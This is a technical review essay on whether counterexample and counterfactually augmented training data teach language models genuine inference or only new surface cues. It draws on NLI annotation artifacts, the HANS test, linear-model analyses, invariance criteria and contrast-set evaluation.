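# Does counterexample data teach language models to judge truth, or only new surface cues?

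## The question, and how shortcuts arise in inference tasks

Counterexample data are training examples on which a faulty rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Developers add them when a language model has probably learned such a rule, hoping that the model will instead rely on what the text means. It may not, because training adjusts a model until its outputs match the answers in the training data, and any feature of the text that predicts those answers can produce a match, even an irrelevant one. A model that gets the added examples right may therefore be relying on their meaning or on something in their wording that also predicts the answer.

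"The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", even though it contains every word of the second sentence. A model that predicts entailment whenever the words match will get this pair wrong. It will correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but only by luck. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used this contrast to explain why a high test score can mislead. If a developer adds a few thousand correctly labelled pairs like the first one to the training data, and the model starts to answer them correctly, we can't tell from the score alone whether it has learned to judge entailment or only learned a new surface cue.

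### The task and its terms

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as the word "not" or a large number of shared words, that predicts the label in some data without making it correct. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue and fails when the cue predicts the wrong label. "Say entailment when all the words match" is a shortcut, and the example of the actor and the judge is a counterexample to it.

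One common way to produce counterexamples is to edit existing examples. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) describe making the smallest edit to a seed example that changes its correct label. Swapping "actor" and "judge" in the premise above is such an edit, and the original and its edited copy form a counterfactual pair. Paraphrase data change the wording but keep the label, because the developer wants the model's answer to stay the same. For example, if the premise becomes "The judge paid the actor", the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" still does not follow.

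### How the cues got into the data

Much of the evidence is based on two English datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,000 sentence pairs, and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), with 433,000. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. For both, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

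Workers who write hypotheses to order develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a worker who was given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock and wrote the false hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding a negation is quick, and enough workers did it that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers tended to add a reason or a purpose. For entailed ones, they made the premise vaguer or cut words from it. The instructions may have made this worse. The worked example for SNLI turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most closely associated with entailment in that dataset.

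To find out how far such habits go, researchers use a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. If the label depended on both sentences, this classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple off-the-shelf classifier based on which words and word pairs occur, and it got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for guessing. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on test items from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on items from other kinds, compared with about 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check with a neural network on ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and it beat guessing on six of the ten. On one of the other datasets, which other researchers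 had generated automatically from annotations of sentence roles, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used the premises.

This does not prove that full models, which see both sentences, use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test sets into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part; on MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap may be partly due to other difficulties in the hard items. The model also scored far above chance for a three-way choice on the hard items, so it was using some information from the premise.

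Removing the examples that give away the answer can create new cues, as the same researchers explain. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue that the answer is not contradiction. These patterns in SNLI come from how often a word appears with each label, not from errors in individual examples. Adding examples also changes those proportions, so a set of counterexamples can introduce a new cue even when every label in it is correct.

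Nor are hurried crowdworkers the only source. *Hypothesis-only Biases* — the 2024 paper

 whose full title is *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) — reports the same fault in hypotheses that language models wrote. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI itself and 88% on items from GPT-4, so GPT-4's hypotheses were easier to guess than the human ones. That matters here because developers increasingly have language models write their training data.

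### Shared words and the HANS test

Unlike negation, which appears in the hypothesis alone, word overlap depends on both sentences, so testing a model with the premise hidden cannot reveal it. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. They found a similar trend in MNLI.

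McCoy and colleagues identified three shortcuts that this pattern would reward: the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. They counted the MNLI training examples that support or contradict each one. The heuristics are nested, so every case of the constituent heuristic is also a case of the subsequence heuristic, and every case of the subsequence heuristic is also a case of the lexical overlap heuristic.

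| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | Where it fails | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

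The lexical overlap rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions are less than a tenth of one percent of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a model could get them all wrong with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" / "I care"). A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

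To see what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each of the thirty templates. They kept the vocabulary plausible so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, and they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

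"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained Google model that was then the state of the art. All four were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, they scored below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. BERT reached 39% on one type of overlap example but scored zero on simple swaps ("The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge"). Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, scoring 76% overall. But they were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and the rest (77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

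BERT's score of zero on sentence pairs that swap subject and object is odd, because other work had shown that it can tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use information it could already represent. When they retrained the models with HANS-like examples added, scores rose sharply, but the models may have just memorised the templates.

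*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the training data cause the problem. They gave Llama-2-7B, a larger and later model, extra training on a set in which every entailed pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. As training went on, its accuracy on the HANS cases with word overlap but no entailment fell towards zero.

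### How newer models do

The original HANS results are seven years old, and models have improved a great deal since then, but BERT still fails on HANS when retrained. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, retrained it on MNLI and found that it labelled 94.7% of HANS as entailment, when the true share is half. *UNMASK* (2026), the source of the table's BERT figures, reports much the same failure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI. Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without extra training.

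| Model | Trained on MNLI? | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Yes | 84.6% | 52.4% | 9.5% (overlap cases only) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On a subset | 92.0% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | On a subset | 92.8% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 91% | 82% | – |

The two mid-sized models do far better than BERT, but they still score below chance on the cases where the heuristics fail, while getting over 99% of the entailed cases right, so the shortcut has weakened but not disappeared. GPT-4o's 82% is harder to interpret because it is a bigger model and also had no MNLI training, and the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models would probably score higher.

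HANS scores can also rise without the model getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The summaries exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "not entailed" more often, which happens to raise scores on HANS.

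The most recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from the test items, which leaves many of them difficult or impossible for people to label, and measured how much of each model's margin over chance survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{score without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{score on intact items} - \text{chance}}$$

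On MNLI, the models that answer directly kept between 36% and 70% of their margin. On ANLI, they kept only 14% to 29%. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool a strong model. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the exception. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the models had simply seen MNLI during training, using 368 new items whose premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their margin on new items in MNLI's style than on new items written to avoid its cues. When the researchers instead removed function words (small words, such as "not", that carry many of the cues), the advantage reversed. Reliance on cues can explain this reversal, but memorisation cannot.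 However, a model that falls back on cues when the nouns are missing may well use the meaning when they are present.

### What a retrained model might have learned

The developer adds thousands of pairs like "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge", all labeled non-entailment. A model could learn at least three different lessons that would each produce correct answers on these pairs.

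The model might have learned to judge the inference by working out who paid whom and whether the hypothesis follows. If so, it would also accept the hypothesis "The judge paid the actor" and handle verbs and sentence patterns that the developer didn't think to include.

It might instead have learned to ignore one cue. Matching words no longer push it towards entailment, which removes a real source of error. But it could still rely on other cues, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

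Or the model might have learned to recognise the added examples by their form, and to answer no whenever it sees a short sentence with two occupations and a passive verb. This would be a new shortcut in place of the old one. A model that uses it will also reject "The judge paid the actor", even though that hypothesis does follow.

Fresh pairs from the developer's own template cannot separate these possibilities, since all three lead to perfect scores. Gao and colleagues used a small arithmetic task to show that training data can leave such a choice open. Each training example has two input numbers and an answer that equals both the first number plus two and the second number minus two, so the examples favour neither rule. After training Llama 3.1 8B on 200 such examples, they tested it on inputs where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives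 3. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

A model that has learned to judge inference has not necessarily learned to judge facts. Entailment is truth given a premise. "The moon is made of cheddar" entails "The moon is made of cheese", and a good NLI system should label the pair that way. A model can be excellent at this and still have no means of telling that both sentences are false. Conversely, Poliak and colleagues point out that a system that sees only the hypothesis might do well by using knowledge of the world, which is a kind of understanding but not inference from the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without the hypothesis cues of MNLI. Models still did well on it when words were removed, because they could answer many of the questions from prior knowledge of biology.

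## What theory says a counterexample can teach

A linear model, which multiplies each feature of the text by a weight and adds up the results, is simple enough that we can work out by hand what a set of counterexamples will teach it. Joshi and He (2021) did this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They showed that counterfactual pairs make such a model stop using its shortcut entirely, provided the edits change every feature that properly bears on the label. If the edits change only some of those features, the model also stops using the ones left unchanged.

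### The linear model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of numerical features. Robust features keep the same relation to the label in every dataset. Spurious features, which stand in for surface cues, may lose that relation or reverse it when the data change. Within each class the features follow a normal distribution, and its mean changes sign with the label:

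$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

Apart from the subscripts the two formulas are identical, so nothing in the training data tells the model which features to trust. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared gap between the prediction and the label. With unlimited data and variances of 1, the answer is

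$$\hat{w} = \mathbb{E}[xx^T]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy] = (I + \mu\mu^T)^{-1}\mu = \frac{\mu}{1+\|\mu\|^2}$$

where μ lists the means of all the features. Each feature gets a weight in proportion to how strongly it tracks the label, and the spurious ones get theirs on the same terms as the rest.

A developer can then add an edited copy of every example, with the label flipped. Joshi and He show that the best edit leaves the spurious features unchanged and shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, which is the shift from the average of the example's own class to the average of the other. Every spurious value therefore occurs once with each label, so its average product with the label is zero. Its average product with the robust features is also zero, so its weight drops to exactly zero. The robust features have the same weights as in an ideal model that doesn't use the cue, μ_r/(1+‖μ_r‖²). The developer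 doesn't need to know what the cue is to get this result.

The same reasoning applies to anything else the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose there are two robust features, r1 and r2, and the editor changes only r1. Then r2 also occurs equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore it along with the cue. Joshi and He illustrate this with a hypothesis about two children who are eating. If the editors always change the verb, the number doesn't help predict the label, so the model may miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

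### A worked case

This example has one feature of each kind, with μ_r1² = 0.3, μ_r2² = 0.7 and μ_s² = 1, so the two robust features together are as informative as the cue. The table gives the weights and two measures of quality, distance and accuracy. The distance is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the ideal model's, on test data where the cue is pure noise. Accuracy treats the sign of the prediction as the model's answer. The accuracies are not in the paper but follow from the weights.

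| Edits to | Weights (r1, r2, s) | Distance from ideal | Accuracy, cue intact | Accuracy, cue is noise | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18, 0.28, 0.33 | 0.17 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| r1 only | 0.42, 0, 0 | 0.27 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| r2 only | 0, 0.49, 0 | 0.09 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 0.27, 0.42, 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

When the cue no longer predicts the label, a model trained with edits to only the weaker feature does worse than one trained with no edits. But if the cue reverses, as word overlap does in the non-entailed half of HANS, the unedited model falls to 50% accuracy while the partly edited one stays at 71%. A developer who checks only a challenge set with the cue reversed would see this gain of about 21 points and miss that the same training lowers accuracy by about 21 points on ordinary test data, where the cue still works. Neither number measures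 whether the model has learned to use all the evidence.

Joshi and He also give a general threshold: partial edits do worse than none when μ_r1² is below about 0.767. This figure rests on a slip in the proof. Expanding the squared distance requires the average product of r1 and r2 on the test data, and the proof sets it to zero. Both features follow the label, so they are correlated, and the average is μ_r1μ_r2. Putting it back gives

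$$\ell_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}, \qquad a = \|\mu_{r1}\|^2$$

compared with 1/6 for no edits, and the two are equal at a = 0.5. The accuracies with a noisy cue cross at the same point. So partial editing does harm over a narrower range than the paper states, though the harm is real. The threshold also depends on how strong the cue is. With μ_s² = 3, partial edits give better accuracy on the noisy-cue data as soon as a exceeds 0.25.

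The weights are exactly zero only when the edited copies make up half of the training data. If they make up a tenth and change only r1, the weights are about 0.28, 0.21 and 0.25. The cue and the neglected robust feature each lose about a quarter of their original weight. Adding fewer edits preserves more of the robust feature's weight, but it preserves the cue's weight equally, because the model still cannot distinguish the two.

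All of this assumes that edits change the robust features and leave the cue alone. If an edit shifts the cue as far as the robust features, the copy is an ordinary example of the other class, and the weights return to their original values. Edits by language models carry this risk. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), on training models that score answers, warns that rewriting an answer to change its quality may also change irrelevant features. To counter this, it adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant features and labels them as ties.

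A developer who already knows the cue can edit the cue instead and keep the label. In the linear model, this removes the cue's weight and leaves every robust feature intact. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) proves more generally that if the training set contains a copy of each example for every value of the cue, and the copies are exact, the expected error equals the error on data where cue and label are unrelated.

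### A more favourable analysis

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion with a linear model of their own. In it a hidden common cause z influences a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant one x₂, but only x₁ influences the label:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The u terms are independent noise. A model trained on exact values of x₁ gives x₂ no weight, even though x₂ correlates with the label, because x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known. If a, b, c and all the variances are 1, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x₁ lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on x₂ from 0 to 0.2, since x₂ now helps predict what the noise hides. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect features, learned from limited data, act like this noise.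 On this account, a model relies on surface cues when it has trouble extracting the meaning.

In this analysis, a counterfactual edit is an intervention that sets x₁ regardless of z. This removes the association between x₂ and the label, so the model stops using x₂ even if its measurement of x₁ is still noisy.

The two analyses are compatible. Kaushik and colleagues analyze a case with a single relevant feature, so an edit to it is automatically complete. The empirical question dividing the analyses is whether real editors, asked for the smallest change that flips a label, cover most of the ways the label can change. Joshi and He's experiments suggest that they often do not.

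Kaushik and colleagues also tested their account. If the words people pick out as decisive correspond to x₁, scrambling those words during training should make a model rely on surface cues and lower its accuracy most on unfamiliar data. They trained a simple sentiment classifier on 1,700 film reviews, which scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Scrambling the decisive words lowered accuracy by about 11% on films and 28.7% on Yelp. Scrambling all the other words lowered film accuracy by about 10% but raised Yelp accuracy by 1.5%.

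The results for inference were less clear. Scrambling the decisive words lowered BERT's performance by about 20% on familiar data and by 21% to 32% on other datasets. Scrambling the rest lowered it by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on the others. The decisive words therefore matter far more, but scrambling the other words never helped. The researchers call their analysis speculative.

### Invariance and its limits

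The linear models leave open what we want from a trained model in general. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z when swapping one value of Z for another never changes its output:

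$$f(X(z_1)) = f(X(z_2)) \quad \text{for every pair of values } z_1, z_2$$

Paraphrase data aim at this, with the wording as Z.

Ordinary datasets don't contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues look for signs of invariance that a developer can measure. The right sign depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label. MNLI's workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. In other datasets, the label comes from readers' reactions to the text, as when shoppers vote on whether a review is helpful. If a common cause links Z to that label, the predictions must be independent of Z across all examples.

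Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. On one set of product reviews, it made models more sensitive to irrelevant edits. On MNLI, where Z marked the presence of a negation word, a penalty based on the right condition greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where models did worst, while slightly lowering overall accuracy. The penalty based on the wrong condition brought no improvement.

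A model can pass such a check without being invariant, because averages can match while individual predictions change. Invariance also does not prove judgment, since a model that gives every input the same answer is perfectly invariant. The MNLI models did this when the penalty was too strong. Under conditions that Veitch and colleagues specify, if only the association between Z and the label changes, the best invariant model on the training data is guaranteed to remain the best invariant model on the new data. A model that is not invariant may still do better, because invariance can require discarding information that is useful everywhere.

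Many of the cues in inference data help determine the label, so invariance to them would be the wrong goal. A model that ignored "not," for example, could not do the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to separate irrelevant features from necessary ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" and word overlap both score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Word overlap is high on necessity because replacing a shared word with anything but a synonym usually breaks the entailment.

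Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels so that a cue predicted nothing, trained RoBERTa-large (a stronger relative of BERT) on examples with the cue or without it, and tested it on the other group. When the cue was a pair of exclamation marks, accuracy barely differed between the groups. When it was word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. Recognizing that "whole week" means "entire week" is a different skill from knowing that northern Canada is cold. Counterexamples can therefore stop overlap from predicting the label without teaching the model the inferences it should use instead.

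### Is every single-word cue suspect?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view of what counts as a surface cue. They call a task a competency problem if no feature alone carries information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i. They argue that all tasks meant to test language understanding should be competency problems. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review, because a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

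Real data drift away from this standard very easily. Suppose a worker who comes across "amazing" in a negative example throws the example out with probability r and draws another. Positive examples with the word all survive, and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones do, so the positive share is

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

A mild bias of r = 0.2 gives 56%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% and only makes the pattern easier to detect. The excess is about one standard error among 100 examples with the word, and about eleven among 10,000. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found detectable correlations for very many words, including "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. Given only a single word, it assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability than it did for words without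 a strong association.

Their analysis also applies to writing counterexamples. Under strong assumptions, which they say real edits won't meet, a set of edited examples is free of single-word cues only if the originals already were, the edits flip every feature, or the edits change the label half the time. Only the last is practical. Editors of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, came fairly close to half. For a typical word, they changed the label in 43% of cases, and most of the cues disappeared. Editors of film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had as many cues as the originals.

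This last result is about the edited examples by themselves. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and the editors keep the word while flipping every label. Then 40% of the edited copies are positive, and the originals and copies together are balanced, as in the linear model. Flipping labels does not balance the words that editors insert. If they keep adding "not" to produce contradictions, "not" becomes a stronger cue.

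Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the strict standard mixes up two properties: whether a word predicts the label, and whether changing the word would change the label. He used a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to separate them. In one example, three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive and three quarters of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but swapping it for "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment, so the cue is worth removing. In another example, four sentence types are equally common: "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". No single word predicts the label, so the data pass Gardner and colleagues' test, but changing any one of these words changes the label.

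Satisfying the test for every word requires perfect balance, which gets harder to achieve as the grammar grows. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that too little balancing leaves cues in the data, while too much removes meaningful signal. Eisenstein concludes that we can identify the dangerous correlations only with knowledge of the task. This reply is persuasive for training data, since a model trained without any ordinary associations would learn less about how people use words. The strict version makes more sense as a standard for test sets, because a test with no single-word cues gives credit only for combining words.

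### Correcting a shortcut after training

If training can't be relied on to remove a cue, a developer might try to cancel it when using the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, study this for cases where the cue is known. An editor produces a version of the input for each value of the cue, and the developer takes a weighted average of the model's predictions on these versions. They prove that some set of weights gives the best possible cue-free prediction. The right weight for each version is the probability of that cue value in the training data, given the relevant content of the text. But the developer can't, in general, determine that probability from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

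A small example shows why. A model grades a maths solution and gives it a 90% chance of being correct when the user says "I think this solution is correct", and 50% when the user says the opposite. In Matton and colleagues' set-up, each cue value shifts the log-odds of the prediction by a fixed amount:

$$\lambda(s) = \log\frac{\text{share of correct training solutions with cue } s}{\text{share of incorrect training solutions with cue } s}$$

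The two predictions determine the difference between the shifts but not the shifts themselves. Different pairs of endorsement rates in the training data can therefore produce the same model behaviour but imply different cue-free answers. If users endorsed 75% of correct solutions and 25% of incorrect ones, the cue-free answer is 75%. The same behaviour results if they endorsed 50% and 10%, where the cue-free answer is 64%, or 90% and 50%, where it is 83%.

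Without the missing weights, the developer can't get accurate probabilities but can still rank inputs in the best possible order, because any fixed weights, such as a plain average, produce that order. Under further assumptions, the developer can recover the missing weights from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the edited texts.

Matton and colleagues tried this on six open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on maths solutions where the user's opinion closely tracked correctness, then reversed the relationship. They measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. Models trained only on the final answer scored 8%, and a plain average over the user's possible opinions raised this to 68%. Models trained from the start on balanced data reached 79%. In theory, the plain average should rank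 solutions as well as any method that ignores the cue, so the gap suggests that the models learned less about grading maths when they could rely on the user's opinion, and cancelling the cue afterwards would not make up for that.

### What linear models leave out

The biggest omission in the linear results is combinations of words. In Eisenstein's four sentence types, the label depends on how "was" or "wasn't" combines with the adjective, so a linear model with one weight per word gives every word a weight of zero and performs at chance, however many examples it sees. Networks can learn such combinations, and most of what we would call understanding a sentence consists of them. The linear results therefore explain how examples shift a model's reliance among features it already has, but not how it might acquire a new one.

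Least squares also leaves out the training process. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the relevant one, so the spurious feature dominates early in training. How easily a network can extract a feature matters too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image models relied on a simple feature rather than a more complicated one that predicted the label better. Two features with equal values of μ, which would be interchangeable in Joshi and He's model, may therefore not be interchangeable in a real one.

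The most important thing the linear model leaves out is pretraining. With unlimited data, its least-squares solution is the same wherever the weights start, so prior knowledge has no effect. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it sees its first counterexample. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the new training data give for it. If a model already represents who did what to whom, a few counterexamples might be enough to make it use that information. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) makes a similar point: a model can generalise well from ambiguous examples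 if its existing biases favour the intended feature. Pretraining could also protect robust features that the editors neglect, which nothing protects in the linear model.

Pretraining does not always help, though. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question-answering models, found that more pretraining data and more parameters generally reduced reliance on shortcuts. One exception was RoBERTa-large, on a cue based on answer length. Pretraining text also contains surface cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) argues that a model learns associations between particular events and particular answers from this text and carries them into every later task. Counterexamples may then have to overcome a cue that does not appear in the developer's own data.

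## Tests that separate judgment from cue-matching

The linear analyses leave out the knowledge a pretrained model already has, so a developer has to test what counterexamples have taught it. The test needs items on which judgment and the surface cue lead to different answers. It also has to catch a model that now treats the old cue as a sign of the opposite label.

### A four-item test

Suppose a model labels statements true or false, and statements beginning "Studies show that" were usually true in its training data. The developer then adds many false statements with the same opening. Four test items cover every combination of truth and cue:

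| Item | Correct answer | Truth-judging model | Old-cue model | Reversed-cue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Studies show that smoking causes lung cancer" | True | True | True | False |
| 2. "Smoking causes lung cancer" | True | True | False | True |
| 3. "Studies show that smoking prevents lung cancer" | False | False | True | False |
| 4. "Smoking prevents lung cancer" | False | False | False | True |

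The old-cue model answers "true" when the phrase appears and "false" when it doesn't, and the reversed-cue model does the opposite. Each gets two of the four items right. On a smaller test, their scores depend on which items the developer picks. The next table also includes a model that answers "false" to everything.

| Test | Truth-judging | Old cue | Reversed cue | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
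| Cue still works (items 1 and 4) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Counterexamples (items 2 and 3) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| False statements with the cue (item 3) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Truth changes, cue stays (items 1 and 3): both right? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cue changes, truth stays (items 1 and 2): same answer? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A developer who has just added counterexamples will probably test on more counterexamples, but a model that has only learned to reverse the cue will get full marks on that test. A much better test uses pairs of items with the same cue, one true and one false. A model that follows the cue, reverses it, or always gives the same answer can't get both items right.

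Real models usually mix judgment with cues. With many statements of each type, a developer can measure the two influences separately. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of "true" answers to statements like items 1 to 4, then

$$\text{truth effect} = \frac{(p_1-p_3)+(p_2-p_4)}{2}, \qquad \text{cue effect} = \frac{(p_1-p_2)+(p_3-p_4)}{2}$$

A model whose shares are 95%, 70%, 40% and 10% has a truth effect of 0.575 and a cue effect of 0.275. Suppose that retraining changes the shares to 70%, 95%, 10% and 40%. Accuracy on the counterexamples rises from 65% to 92.5%, but the model is no better at telling true statements from false ones, because its truth effect is still 0.575. The cue effect has reversed, from 0.275 to −0.275.

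A model can score perfectly on all four items by using another shortcut. For example, a model that calls every statement with "prevents" false would pass but get "Vaccination prevents measles" wrong. The developer needs many topics and verbs, with each verb appearing in both true and false statements.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of changing the answer while keeping the cue into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A researcher makes small edits to an item from an existing test set, usually changing its correct label. The edits leave most of the wording alone, so they tend to preserve the original's cues. The original and its edited copies form a contrast set.

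Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write the edits, because they know best what the dataset should measure. They also advise against checking edits against a model while writing them, since that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. Contrast sets differ in this way from adversarial examples, where an attacker looks for changes that alter the model's answer but not the correct one.

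The main score is consistency. A model f gets credit for a set C(x) around an item x only if it answers every member correctly:

$$\text{consistency} = \text{share of sets in which } f(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The set here includes the original item. When a pair has opposite labels, random guessing between the two labels gets both items right 25% of the time. A model that relies only on a cue present in both versions gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency.

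Ten datasets got contrast sets in this way. For most of them, each edit took one to three minutes. Here are five of the results, from models that were strong at the time:

| Task | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
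| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Parsing: which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The drops ranged from 4.6 to 25.7 points across all ten datasets. These are old models, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing how the test behaves.

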